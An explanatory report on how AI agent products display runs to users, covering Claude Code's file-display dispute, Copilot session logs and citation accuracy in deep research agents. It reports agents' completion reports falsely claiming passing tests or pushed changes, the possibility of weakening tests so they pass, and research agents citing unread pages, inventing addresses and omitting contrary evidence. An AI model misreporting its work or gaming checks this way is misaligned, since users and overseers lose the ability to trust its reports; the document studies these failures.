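# What AI agent products show users about the work they delegate

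## What an agent run records and what reaches the user

An AI agent uses a language model to work through a task in many steps, with tools such as a web search, a command line or a browser. Companies sell agents that write code, research questions and operate websites for people who then have to judge whether the work was done properly. The software stores detailed records of each run, including messages, requests to tools, results and times. Users see part of this material, along with the model's own description of its work. Products differ in which parts they show, and this affects how likely a user is to notice a mistake.

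### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs software around it, called a harness or scaffold. The harness sends the model a prompt. The model's output may contain a tool call, a structured request that gives a tool's name and arguments, such as a command to run or a web address to open. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model for its next output. This loop repeats until the model produces an output with no tool call, and the user receives that output as the answer. GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents the command-line version of its Copilot agent, describes each pass through the loop as exactly one call to the model, containing the user's request and all earlier tool calls and results.

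Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, illustrates the cycle with a request to fix failing tests. The model calls for the test command, and the harness returns three failures. On the next pass, the model reads two files. It then edits one of them and runs the tests again, and all three pass. On the fourth and last pass, it replies in plain text: "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." A bigger job can chain dozens of tool calls. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) writes that OpenAI's coding agent could make hundreds in response to a single message.

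Each pass adds entries to the list. In Bolin's example, these are a reasoning item, a tool call with its arguments, and the tool's output, which has the same identifier as the call. The reasoning item contains a short readable summary and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt, so a user who keeps the whole list on a laptop still can't read the model's full reasoning.

The model's working copy of this history loses detail as a long run goes on. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a run approaches the limit, Codex and Claude Code replace older material with a shorter version, a step engineers call compaction. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost, and gives developers a way to archive the full transcript beforehand. An agent that hands part of a task to a helper agent also misses the details of that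 work, because the helper returns only its final response. So at the end of a long run, the model may describe early steps from a summary, even where the stored record of those steps is intact.

### Four layers of one run

The run record is everything the product or its maker stores about one run. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of such records and distinguishes five kinds of content: the state and identity of the agents taking part, the inputs and results of each operation, measurements such as time and cost, any reasoning that the system exposes, and the permissions that applied. Run records grow quickly. In the example session in OpenAI's developer guide *Tracing*, three cooperating agents produced 11 model responses and 10 tool calls in 1 minute 37 seconds, using about 252,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

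The activity trace is the part of the run record that the product shows the user. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) lists what current products include in it: an overview of planned steps, descriptions of actions and the reasons for them, summaries of groups of actions, citations, and screenshots where the agent used a browser. Product teams decide how much of this to show. Anthropic's documentation describes three options for developers building on its agent loop: deliver only the final result, add progress updates that name the tools called, or stream the output live. Users may object to what a team leaves out, as Claude Code users did when a display hid file names.

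A reasoning summary is a shortened text that the product shows in place of the model's own reasoning. In Codex, it has a heading, such as one about adding a diagram to a file, and a few sentences in the first person. It often appears in the same column as the tool calls, so it is easy to read as another log entry. But a tool call is the request that the harness executed, whereas the summary is prose about what the model was working on.

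The completion report is the agent's closing message describing what it did and found. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such reports with the logs of real coding sessions. The harness writes the log as calls happen and the model writes the report afterwards, so the log is an independent check on the report. Across 5,115 sessions, the average report referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. A language model given only the report recovered roughly a fifth of the types of action in the log.

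Some of this shortening is harmless, since few users need to read about every file the agent opened. The cases that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand are more troubling. One agent reported that all tests passed, although its log contained only file reads and text searches. Another reported pushing changes to a shared repository when it had only checked the repository's status. All the sessions came from coding agents, 83% of them from Claude Code, so the figures may not apply to agents that book hotels or write research reports.

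### Who reads each layer, and where the format came from

Developers read the run record to find out why a run failed or cost too much. End users mostly see the activity trace, the reasoning summary and the completion report. To establish what staff and their agents did, a company auditor starts from the organisation's audit log, which records who did what and when. Audit logs may leave out the content of the work, in which case the auditor also needs an export of the run record.

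In *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 employees of one large technology company who had built multi-agent systems and used them in their own work. One wanted developers to see the inner workings for debugging. Another thought end users benefit from higher-level summaries that build trust, and a third asked for audit logs and step-by-step traces that both groups could follow. These are builders' opinions about users, all from one company, and a summary that builds trust is useful only if the work deserves that trust. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue that one trace rarely serves every reader, because a full trace may expose sensitive data and a compressed one may omit evidence that someone needs to dispute a decision. They recommend a separate view for each role, with all views linked by a shared identifier for each action.

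Much of what users now see nevertheless follows the developer's format. OpenAI's tracing dashboard divides a session into turns, or cycles of work, and each turn into recorded steps called spans. Each span has a duration, a status, and recorded inputs and outputs. Developers can export the data in the format of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending events and measurements from software to a monitoring system. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places agent traces in this tradition of monitoring distributed software, alongside an older web standard for recording where data came from.

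Products probably show users the agent's log largely for convenience. The agent loop already produces a stream of messages, and Codex converts that stream into events that an interface can display. Printing them in order takes little extra design work, whereas a display built to help users check the answer would need to differ between a code change and a hotel booking. Coding agents also had an audience of programmers, who were used to reading logs. *From Watching to Steering* (2026), which describes an experimental coding interface, treats a linear conversation log as the conventional display for chat-based coding agents and offers a hierarchy of expandable cards instead. Logs suit web agents less well. *HANSEL* (2026), which presents a tool for checking web agents' answers, describes raw logs as verbose and inconsistent between frameworks, with much of the metadata irrelevant to finding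 the evidence behind an answer.

### An invented example: the wrong dates

In this invented example, a user asks an agent to find the cheapest refundable hotel in Lisbon for three nights, from 14 to 17 May. The agent makes twelve tool calls in a browser. At step 4, it mistakenly sets the date filter to 15 to 18 May. It makes no further errors as it filters for free cancellation, sorts by price, opens several hotel listings and reads their terms. It then recommends the Hotel Aurora at €288.

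| Layer | What it displays | Whether the error is visible |
|---|---|---|
| Run record | The request for 14 to 17 May; the call at step 4 with 15 and 18 May as arguments; the pages that came back; the status "completed" on all twelve steps | Yes, to a reader who compares the call with the request |
| Activity trace with short labels | "Set dates", "Filtered by free cancellation", "Sorted by price" | No |
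| Activity trace with screenshots | The booking site, with 15 to 18 May in the date box | Yes, if the user opens the right image and reads the box |
| Reasoning summary | "Looking for refundable rooms on the requested dates" | No, and the wording suggests that the dates are right |
| Completion report | "The cheapest refundable hotel for your three nights is the Hotel Aurora, at €288" | No, unless the report repeats the dates |

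The run record doesn't mark step 4 as a fault. The booking site accepted the dates and returned valid prices, so a developer scanning for failed or slow steps would pass over it. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a proposal for standard session logs, states that a log covers what happened in a session and that the outcome needs separate evidence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues observe that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. The price page led the agent to the Hotel Aurora but doesn't justify that choice, because it showed prices for the wrong nights.

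The later steps make the mistake harder to suspect, because a user who skims the trace sees a sensible procedure and the number of nights is still three. An auditor whose log records only the employee's name, the time and the site visited could not detect the error. The simplest safeguard for the user would be a completion report that states the dates the agent searched, taken from the tool call.

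### Three families of product

Coding agents, research agents and operator-style agents give users different material to check. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot read and edit files and run commands. Their most useful display is often the diff, a line-by-line view of what changed in a file, because it lets the user inspect the work itself rather than rely on the agent's description of it. Bolin notes that a coding agent's main output is often the code on the user's machine, even though every turn ends with a message.

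Research agents, which companies usually market as "deep research", search for sources, read them and write a report with citations. Their activity trace commonly appears in a side panel that lists searches, pages read and interim notes. The user can open a cited page, but the panel doesn't show sources the agent never looked for.

Operator-style agents, named after OpenAI's Operator, act through a browser or desktop by reading screens, clicking and typing. Perplexity's browser Comet is another example. These agents can show a live view or a series of screenshots, and their actions may change something outside the product, such as an order or a booking. The agent families overlap. ChatGPT Agent has both a browser and a command line, and people use Claude Code for work other than programming. Experiments such as those Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran can test how well any of these displays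 helps people find errors.

### What the AI Agent Index found

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) surveyed what 30 prominent agents offered their users. Seven of its authors filled in 45 fields per agent from public documentation, websites, demonstrations and papers. They opened accounts to look at the interfaces where they could, but did not test how the agents behaved. The makers had four weeks to correct the entries, and only 4 of the 30 entries drew substantive comments. The counts describe products as documented around the snapshot date of 31 December 2025.

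Staufer and colleagues found detailed action traces with visible reasoning for 10 of the 30 agents. Another 6 showed summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. Much of the remainder is uncertain because public information on many agents sold to businesses did not establish whether customers could monitor individual runs. Staufer and colleagues separately recorded usage monitoring, meaning statistics on activity and consumption. For this, 12 of the 30 agents offered nothing or only a notice when the user reached a rate limit. These 12 may overlap with the 10 and the 6, since an agent can show every tool call and still provide no usage statistics.

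The distinction between visible and summarised reasoning is also less clear than the counts suggest. The Index's entry for Claude Code describes its reasoning as visible "albeit summarized", next to a list of to-dos. The counts can't be converted into figures for coding, research and operator-style agents, because the Index sorts its products into 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 business platforms. It places Claude Code among the chat applications and excludes tools that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot.

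## How coding agents show commands, file access and changes

Coding agents work inside tools programmers already use: a terminal, a code editor, or a pull request, which is a proposal to merge changes into a shared project. Their activity traces list each file read, search, command or edit on its own row. A long run can fill hundreds of rows, and products differ in how much of each row they show by default.

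### What a developer sees during a run

Claude Code runs mainly in a terminal. Its default view reduces each tool call to a summary, according to Anthropic's *Settings reference* as of late November 2026. For a shell command (an instruction to the operating system), the summary shows the command and the number of lines it printed. Pressing Ctrl+O expands the whole transcript. The `verbose` setting prints the full input and output of every call as it happens. The `focus` view shows only the user's last prompt, one line about the tool calls with counts of changed lines, and the final answer.

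Agents usually run tests as shell commands, so the same rule applies to test results. If a test suite prints 240 lines, the developer sees the test command and the line count, but the passes and failures are hidden. To learn the result, the developer has to expand the row, rerun the tests or rely on the model's account.

A newer "fullscreen" display, which Anthropic still labels a research preview, lets the user click a single row to expand that call and its output without opening the whole transcript. The display can also write out the entire conversation with all output expanded so that the user can search it. If the user closes a compacted session and later resumes it, they can scroll up only to the point of compaction, and the earlier messages remain only in a file on disk.

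Claude Code shortens its display of calls to outside services even further. It reaches services such as Slack through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting agents to other software. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Interactive mode* gives "Called slack 3 times" as an example of the line users see by default. The line doesn't show which channel the agent used or whether it read or posted messages. Pressing Ctrl+O shows each call separately.

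Users can open a separate transcript for each subagent, or helper agent. While viewing it, they can type `/btw` followed by a question about what the subagent did, according to the November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Interactive mode*. The model answers from the transcript without using any tools. The answer is another model-written account, so a user who doubts it still has to read the transcript.

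Two changes Anthropic made in November 2026 suggest that users could easily lose track of subagents' activity. It added a list of finished subagents, so that users can reopen one after it has left the display or after a restart. It also added a notice for a failure in auto mode, in which an automatic check can approve tool calls in the user's place. The notice covers cases where the check returns no answer about a subagent's call, for which the main view previously showed nothing.

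GitHub Copilot's cloud agent runs in the background on its own development machine, and the developer follows its work through a session log on GitHub's website, in a code editor or from the command line. The log streams live and shows the model's running commentary and the tools it used to study the project, make changes and check them. An overview gives the session's status, length and token use. A developer who notices a problem can stop the session or send a correction, which Copilot acts on after finishing its current tool call.

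| What the agent does | Claude Code, default view | Claude Code, on request | Copilot cloud agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads or searches files | A short summary row | Full input and output of each call | Tool calls in the session log |
| Runs commands or tests | The command and a count of output lines | The full output | Tool calls in the session log |
| Edits files | Diffs in the terminal; in a wide fullscreen terminal, a diff panel opens by itself | All uncommitted changes, or the edits from one turn | Commits, each with a link to the log |
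| Uses an outside service | A count of calls to that service | Each call separately | Tool calls in the session log |
| Hands work to a subagent | Little of the subagent's own activity | The subagent's transcript | GitHub's guide to sessions describes no separate view |

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, normally shows the name of each file its agent reads. In January 2026 a user reported that the names were missing in a forum thread titled *In 2.3 the "Read" tool calls are missing filename in chat*. Cursor staff treated this as a display problem and suspected it was caused by a connected MCP server that made many tool calls.

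Qwen Code, a terminal agent that competes with Claude Code, starts in its detailed view, so a terminal interface doesn't require a short default. Qwen's *Compact Mode Design* notes that the two products also differ in what Ctrl+O does. It saves a lasting preference in Qwen Code but shows the details temporarily in Claude Code.

### Why code is a favourable case

When an agent edits a program, the changed files are the product, and the user can see the changes directly in the diff. The user who got the hotel recommendation in the Lisbon example had nothing comparable to inspect.

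Tests add a second check that doesn't depend on what the agent reports. Rerunning them would have exposed the false report of passing tests that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found.

Mistakes are easy to reverse, but only if somebody notices them. Version control software, usually git, stores earlier versions of a project, so a developer can throw away a bad change. In Claude Code, pressing Esc twice lets the user restore the code, the conversation or both to an earlier point. A pull request keeps the agent's changes out of the main project until somebody merges them.

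In Claude Code's fullscreen display, the `/diff` command opens a panel beside the conversation that shows changes to files. The panel refreshes whenever the agent edits a file or runs a shell command. The developer can compare the current files with those at the start of the session, at the last commit (a saved version of the project) or at the point where the current line of work split from the main one. The choice matters because uncommitted changes may include the developer's own edits. In a terminal at least 144 columns wide, the panel opens automatically when the agent starts editing.

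The panel leaves test files and generated files out of its list until the user clicks a line showing how many there are. This presumably keeps attention on the program itself. But an agent can make a failing test pass by weakening the test, and the panel would initially hide that change. A developer who relies on the tests therefore has reason to open the test files first.

### What a diff cannot show

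A diff shows only what an agent changed, so a reviewer can't tell from it which files the agent failed to read. Suppose an agent writes a new function for formatting dates because it never opened the shared library that already has one. Each line of the diff may be correct and the tests may pass, so only a reviewer who knows the library would notice the duplication. A list of the files the agent read would help, but the reviewer would still need to know that the library should be on it.

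The diff also doesn't show which tests the agent ran, if any. GitHub says Copilot can run tests and linters (programs that check code for common faults) on its machine before it submits changes. A reviewer has to open the log to see whether it did so for a given change, or else run the tests again.

Shell commands cause the most serious gaps. A command can alter a database, install software, delete a file elsewhere on the machine or send data to a server. The project's diff shows none of these effects, and git can't undo them. Inside the project, git skips new files that match the developers' ignore list, and these files often hold local settings and passwords. The activity trace shows the command, but if the command starts a script, its row shows the script and not every file the script touched.

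Anthropic documents two more gaps in `/diff`. Its single-turn views show only edits made with the agent's file-editing tool, so changes the agent made through shell commands appear only in the whole-project view. `/diff` also omits edits to files inside a submodule, which is a git project contained in another.

Some of these risks need a control rather than a better display. At the end of October 2026, Anthropic added a setting that makes Claude Code's file-editing tools refuse any path outside the working folders. The release note doesn't mention shell commands, which can also write files. Anthropic also changed how users approve blocked calls after the fact, which they do from a list of recent ones. Since that day, Claude Code has refused the approval if the user can't read the full call, including when the terminal window is too short to show it. Few of these products make approval depend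 on what the user can see.

### The dispute over "Read 3 files"

In early 2026, many Claude Code users found that they could no longer see which files the agent was reading. Earlier versions had printed a row for each file. Sawers (2026), in *Claude Code hid file-access data*, describes a display that listed `package.json`, `tsconfig.json` and `README.md` with the number of lines read from each. Version 2.1.20 replaced such rows with a single line, "Read 3 files", and shortened searches to "Searched for 1 pattern". A developer writing as Yoshi published a post titled "Claude Code is Being Dumbed Down", and in February the argument spread to Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers.

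Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, answered there that the main reason was the volume of output. At launch, he wrote, the model could work unattended for less than 30 seconds before it went wrong; a year later it often ran for minutes, hours or days. That much output was overwhelming in a terminal, which has little space, a single font size and, in some cases, slow rendering. He argued that users wanted to pick out what mattered, such as file edits and particular tool calls, and could ask for the rest. Anthropic staff had used the new display for over a month, and he said most users preferred it.

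The objections were mostly about being able to steer the agent. One chief technology officer wanted to see the file paths in the first three seconds and then move on to another task. The officer explained that in a large company's code, files containing the word "payment" may belong to quite different parts of the business, so the agent's first choice of files shows whether it has picked the right part. If it hasn't, the developer can press Esc to stop it before it builds anything on the wrong files.

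Interrupting the agent early also saves money. Another user often stopped it after seeing what it was reading and added a little context, which the user estimated saved thousands of tokens. This also left more room in the model's limited working memory. Several people asked what they could do with only a count, since they can't tell from knowing that the agent has read two files whether those were the right ones.

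File names also matter for security. "Read 3 files" looks the same whether the agent opened documentation or a file of passwords, so a developer who sees only that line can't spot an improper read and object to it.

The most specific complaint came from a screen-reader user who runs technology at an accessibility company. Screen readers speak text in order, so this developer couldn't skim a long log as a sighted user can. The developer got nothing useful from the new default, while the detailed mode added subagent transcripts, reasoning text and whole files to the audio. The old rows, which showed paths and search patterns, had provided a usable level of detail, and the developer asked for an on-off setting to bring them back. According to a comment in the same exchange, Codex was not a good alternative because its display made the screen reader repeat text and read out stray symbols.

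Anthropic changed what `verbose` meant rather than restoring the old default. Cherny explained that verbose mode now showed file paths, and that users could reach the reasoning text, subagent output and other details with Ctrl+O. Many people missed this because they knew verbose mode as the setting that printed everything. Cherny repeatedly told people who said they didn't want verbose mode that it now did what they asked. He eventually agreed that the team should probably have renamed it. One developer whose scripts used verbose output for logging now faced rebuilding them.

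Neither side had much evidence about users in general. Cherny gave no figures for the preference he reported, and people who join a complaint thread are seldom typical users. A few commenters wanted even less output, including one who wanted to hide all the code. The developers had the better argument about file names, because a name takes up little more room than a count and gives the reader something to act on. Cherny's case is stronger for hiding full file contents, and for runs with hundreds of reads, where few people would go through the paths.

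He also wrote that the team might hide more as models became more reliable, but that "I don't think we're there yet". One weakness in this reasoning is that a more reliable agent, though it makes fewer errors per run, also gets longer and more consequential tasks, and its users fall out of the habit of checking. Cherny made a related argument about the model's reasoning text, saying that Claude Code hid it because most people didn't look at it.

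### Workarounds and the display in late 2026

Claude Code still kept the hidden details in session logs on the user's machine. One developer, who had found the default view too sparse and verbose mode too noisy, built claude-devtools, a free program that reconstructs the trace from these logs. Sawers reports that it shows reads, searches and edits in order, separates the work of subagents and breaks down token use by file.

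Another workaround is a third-party patch that changes Claude Code's own display. Its page, *Show File in Collapsed Read*, gives the example of a row that reads "Read 3 files" followed by the three paths in brackets. According to the page, Claude Code already shows the paths while a read is in progress but drops them when the row collapses. This temporary display would partly meet the demand for a look in the first seconds if the developer is watching, but without the patch, anyone who comes back later sees only the count.

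In late November 2026 the short summary was still the default. The documentation now describes `verbose` as showing the full input and output of every call, which is more than the file paths Cherny promised in February. If that description is exact, the middle option is gone again, because none of the three documented views is the ordinary one with only file paths added. Clicking a single row in fullscreen comes closest. But Claude Code uses its older display for most sessions in screen-reader mode, so screen-reader users, who most need a middle option, mostly can't click a row this way.

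Anthropic's newer additions are mainly summaries. When a user returns after at least three minutes away, Claude Code shows a one-line recap of at most 400 characters. A feature called "You should know", off by default, has a second agent occasionally reread the conversation for one thing the user may have missed, such as a compromise the main agent made without mentioning it. The second agent can't open files or run commands, so it can catch a doubtful claim in the conversation but can't test the code.

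### Commits that link to the agent's log

Developers often judge a change long after the run, working from the commit's diff and short message rather than the agent's display. In March 2026, GitHub began including a link to the session log in the message of every commit by Copilot's cloud agent. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* describes using the link to understand a change during review or to trace it later for an audit.

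The link gives reviewers some information that the diff lacks. A reviewer who wonders why the agent removed a safety check can look up what it read beforehand. The log also shows whether the agent ran the tests and, if so, whether it ran them before or after its last edit. Without the link, many reviewers would have trouble finding the log, because GitHub lists a session only for people who started it or gave Copilot instructions in it.

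Each commit also names Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author, so a reviewer knows whom to ask. GitHub marks the commits "Verified" because they are digitally signed, which confirms where they came from but not that the code works. Each commit contains only a link to the log. GitHub calls the link permanent, but it is useful only while the log is kept and only to people who can open it.

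Claude Code has a similar link, with narrower coverage. In sessions that run in the cloud or that the user controls remotely, the software instructs the model by default to add the session's address to commits and pull requests, so the link appears only if the model follows the instruction. Commits from ordinary terminal sessions normally include a line naming the model as co-author, but no link to a log. Users can turn off both the link and the co-author line, so a commit without them may still be an agent's work.

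## Activity panels and source lists in research agents

A research agent gives the user a written report, so there is no diff to read and there are no tests to rerun. The user can check the citations in the text, the list of sources, and the side panel that tracks the agent's work, here called the activity panel. Products differ in how much of this they show and how much they keep after the run.

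### From question to report

In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) asked several research agents which of two approaches to AI models that handle both text and pictures looks more promising. One approach breaks a picture into tokens, as language models do with words. The other builds on Stable Diffusion, which makes a picture by gradually removing noise.

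A user who puts this question to ChatGPT's deep research may first have to answer clarifying questions, such as which uses matter most. ChatGPT then proposes a research plan, which the user can edit before the run starts. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, a help page from late November 2026, the user can follow the progress live, interrupt it and change which sources the agent may use. Popular Science's undated guide *How to use ChatGPT as a personal AI research assistant* describes a panel that opens when the user clicks the progress bar. The panel lists the agent's web searches and actions, with a summary of the reasoning behind them. The finished report opens in a full-screen view with a "sources used" section and an activity history.

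Gemini Deep Research also begins with a plan that the user can edit. Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* says that a report usually takes 5 to 10 minutes and that users can leave the chat while they wait. Google's *Deep Research* describes a "thinking panel" that shows what the model has learnt so far and its planned next steps. Gemini has also listed websites as it browsed them, so users could open and read the pages themselves, according to a write-up by the conference organiser AI Engineer of a 2025 talk.

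Anthropic's *Use research on Claude*, from June 2026, describes a simpler sequence in which the user switches research on and asks a question, and Claude runs a series of searches that build on each other before returning an answer with citations. The help page doesn't mention a plan to approve or a panel to watch, though the product may show more than the page describes. Perplexity's agent, as a user described it in early 2025 in *Thoughts on Perplexity Deep Research, after 24 hours of heavy use*, started researching without asking anything first. Mistral's *Deep Research* describes more detail for the user, with an editable plan before the research and a progress display with search summaries and reasoning during it.

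Users usually see least of the stage between reading and writing. *Who is the Agent to Blame* (2026), which traces errors in research reports to the part of the agent that made them, describes an agent with a planner, researchers and a writer. Each researcher writes roughly a page of notes with its own numbered references, and the writer turns the plan, the notes and a shared list of web addresses into the report. The writer may therefore work from a note about a web page rather than the page itself. It also has to merge several sets of reference numbers, and a mistake there would attach the wrong source to a correct sentence. Gemini's thinking panel, which describes the model's findings, probably comes closest to showing users these notes.

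### Pages read and pages cited

A research agent doesn't necessarily open every page its searches find, or cite every page it opens. ChatGPT lists the sources it used separately from its activity history, but OpenAI doesn't say whether "used" means cited or only read. Gemini shows a live list of the sites it browses and puts the citations in its report. United Nations University's *Deep Research Revolutionizing Information Synthesis with AI* describes a test in which Perplexity's agent scanned 120 academic websites and cited eight sources, none of them relevant.

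OpenAI's help page describes an activity record that stays with the finished report for as long as the chat exists. Google's and Anthropic's help pages don't describe one. Google lets users find old reports only if they have its Keep Activity setting on, and doesn't mention whether the thinking panel is saved with them.

None of the three help pages describes marking searches that found nothing. ChatGPT's list of searches presumably includes them, but the user would have to guess which they were. This is a loss because a failed search is also evidence. If the agent searched three times for a direct comparison of image tokens and diffusion and found none, the reader should be less confident in its conclusion.

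Agents also cite pages they never opened. Singha Roy and colleagues examined the logs of two models with web search as they answered 65 questions. OpenAI's Luna 5.6 opened 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 fetched the full page for 2%. Each model opened none of its cited pages in about two-thirds of its reports. Luna worked almost entirely from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, or roughly 90 words. The companies' deep research products may open more pages than these models did, but an ordinary citation doesn't show whether the agent read the whole page or only a snippet.

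### Tracing one claim back to its sources

One report on the question about pictures concluded that image tokens looked more promising than a design centred on Stable Diffusion. Singha Roy and colleagues set out the evidence in the papers it cited. A reader who wanted to check this one sentence would have to:

1. Open the first source, a paper on an image-token model called Emu3. It loads, so the page exists.
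2. Find the relevant passage, since a link often leads only to the top of a document. (On some websites it also loses the filters or page state that the agent saw.)
3. Compare the passage with the claim. Emu3 beat SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, when people judged the pictures, so the source supports the claim.
4. Read further in the same paper, where a table gives Emu3 a lower score than SDXL on an automated test called GenEval.
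5. Open the second source, a paper on a model called Show-o, and look for the evidence there.
6. Open the other papers in the source list. One, on a model called Transfusion, has results showing that the claim holds only under certain conditions.

A reader can open the link to confirm that the page exists, then read the passage to confirm that it supports the report's conclusion. But they will find the evidence that the report played down only if they keep going after the citation has checked out, which most readers have no reason to do. Singha Roy and colleagues extracted about seven such conclusions from each report, so checking every one in a report this way would take around forty steps.

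### How often citations fail

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked for invented web addresses in stored reports that 2025 versions of the products had written in answer to 100 research questions. It counted an address as invented if it didn't load and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had never saved a copy. By this test, OpenAI's deep research had invented 3.5% of its 4,121 addresses. Gemini's had invented 13.3% of its 11,309, an average of about 15 per report. The archive is incomplete, so some of these pages may once have existed.

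Invented addresses are also the easiest fault to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links before answering, the share of confirmed dead links fell below 1% for all three. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test built on unsolved biomedical questions, agents invented only 0.7% of 4,863 identifiers for papers and trials. *OpenBioRQ* warns that a real identifier can still belong to a paper that doesn't support the claim.

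For *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran 303 questions through the products' public websites in August 2025. Of these, 168 were on debated issues and 135 came from experts in various fields. They split each answer into statements and had a language model judge whether each listed source supported each statement. The table's last column comes from Rao and colleagues, and the rest from Narayanan Venkit and colleagues.

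| Product | Listed sources never cited | Citations whose source supports the statement | Relevant statements with no support in any listed source | One-sided answers to debate questions | Invented web addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT deep research | 0% | 79.1% | 12.5% | 54.7% | 3.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 14.5% | 50.3% | 53.6% | 80.1% | 13.3% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 57.5% | 58.0% | 97.5% | 63.1% | Not tested |
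| Copilot Think Deeper | 32.6% | 62.1% | 90.2% | 94.8% | Not tested |
| You.com deep research | 66.3% | 72.3% | 74.6% | 63.1% | Not tested |
| Claude's research mode | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

These figures are rough. The judging model's assessments of whether sources supported statements correlated only moderately (0.62) with those of human annotators. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues give Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in their table but 40.3% in their text. Perplexity's reports averaged about six citations, more than half of which were accurate, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that almost none of its relevant statements had support in any listed source. The table is more reliable as evidence that bad citations were common in every product tested than as a ranking of the products.

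*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in newer models. It tested 14 models on 130 questions, using the team's own research agent. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the specific facts in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. The scoring was strict, since an uncertain verdict counted as a failure and a citation at the end of a passage had to support all the uncited sentences before it. Even so, a user who clicks a link and glances at the page will usually find the right subject and may look no further.

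Singha Roy and colleagues measured how often reports leave out evidence that weakens a claim, which they call smoothing. Their method searches a report's cited documents for evidence for and against its main conclusions. A judging model then scores each conclusion from 1 to 5 by how far it goes beyond the evidence, and they treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading. Across four sets of questions, 85% to 93% of Gemini Deep Research's conclusions scored 3 or more, and at least 22% scored 4 or 5. Two OpenAI models with web search scored 4 or 5 on no more than about 4% of their conclusions. A human annotator agreed with the judging model on only 62% of the claims it scored 3 or more, so the true rates are probably lower.

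Two common faults were stating the result of a particular experiment as a general rule and combining findings that nobody had tested together. One report concluded that three techniques for speeding up a model would keep it fast at any size, when the sources had shown only that each could save computing in some settings.

Reading the sources helped only when combined with instructions to match claims to the evidence. When the models had both the full text of their cited documents and these instructions, the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Claude Sonnet 5. A record of which pages the agent opened would therefore help the user judge the report, but it would not be enough reason to trust it.

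The method searches only the documents that a report cites, so it doesn't count evidence that the agent found and dropped, or never found. The figures for one-sided answers give a limited indication of these omissions. An answer to a debate question, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", counted as one-sided if it gave points for only one side.

### What a source list leaves out

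A source list shows the pages an agent found, which depend on its queries. An agent that searched only for the advantages of image tokens would produce a list of sources that support its conclusion. Even if the panel also lists the queries, users can spot a gap only if they know what should be there, as with a coding agent's list of files. Someone who asked for a report because the subject was new to them probably wouldn't notice the gap.

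The source list also presents every page the same way, whether the agent read it in full or saw only a snippet. Snippets seldom include text from the body of a paper, where qualifications tend to be.

A reader also can't tell whether the agent drew its conclusion from the sources or found sources for a conclusion it already had. Onweller and colleagues note that some systems write the text first and add citations afterwards. In *OpenBioRQ*, one model supplied clinical trial identifiers from what it had learnt in training. An activity history can help if it records both when the agent opened each page and when it wrote each sentence, because a page the agent first opened after drafting a sentence can't have been the basis for that sentence.

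*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should instead link every key claim to specific evidence, including evidence that contradicts it. Even with a complete log of actions, readers have to work out which page is relevant to which sentence. Links would shorten the six steps above considerably, but they couldn't include evidence the agent never found.

### The labour illusion

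If activity panels help users so little with checking, companies may have another reason to show them. Seeing work being done can make a wait more tolerable and the result seem more valuable. Buell and Norton tested this in *The Labor Illusion* (2011), long before research agents existed. In their first experiment, 266 people searched for the same trip on a simulated travel website. Some got results at once. Others waited between 10 and 60 seconds and saw either a progress bar alone or a progress bar with a changing list of the sites being searched and the fares found.

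Everyone received identical itineraries and prices. People who had watched the search rated the service at 5.36 on a seven-point scale, against 4.96 for those who had seen only the bar. The difference appeared at every length of wait, although ratings tended to fall as the wait grew.

In the second experiment, 118 people used two rival travel sites, one instant and one slow, and chose between them. When the slow site displayed its search, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a 60-second wait. When it displayed only a progress bar, 42% preferred it after 30 seconds and 23% after 60 seconds. Both searches were animations. A later experiment varied how many sites the service actually searched, and this made no difference to how much people valued the service.

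*Worth the Wait* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) is the closest large test with AI. It uses compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. When a model had already answered the same question, the site chose at random whether to generate a fresh answer, which the visitor watched appear, or show the stored answer all at once. For 265 texts that visitors saw in both forms, the same text won 57% of decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters also judged the instant version less complete and called it incorrect more often, though the wording was identical.

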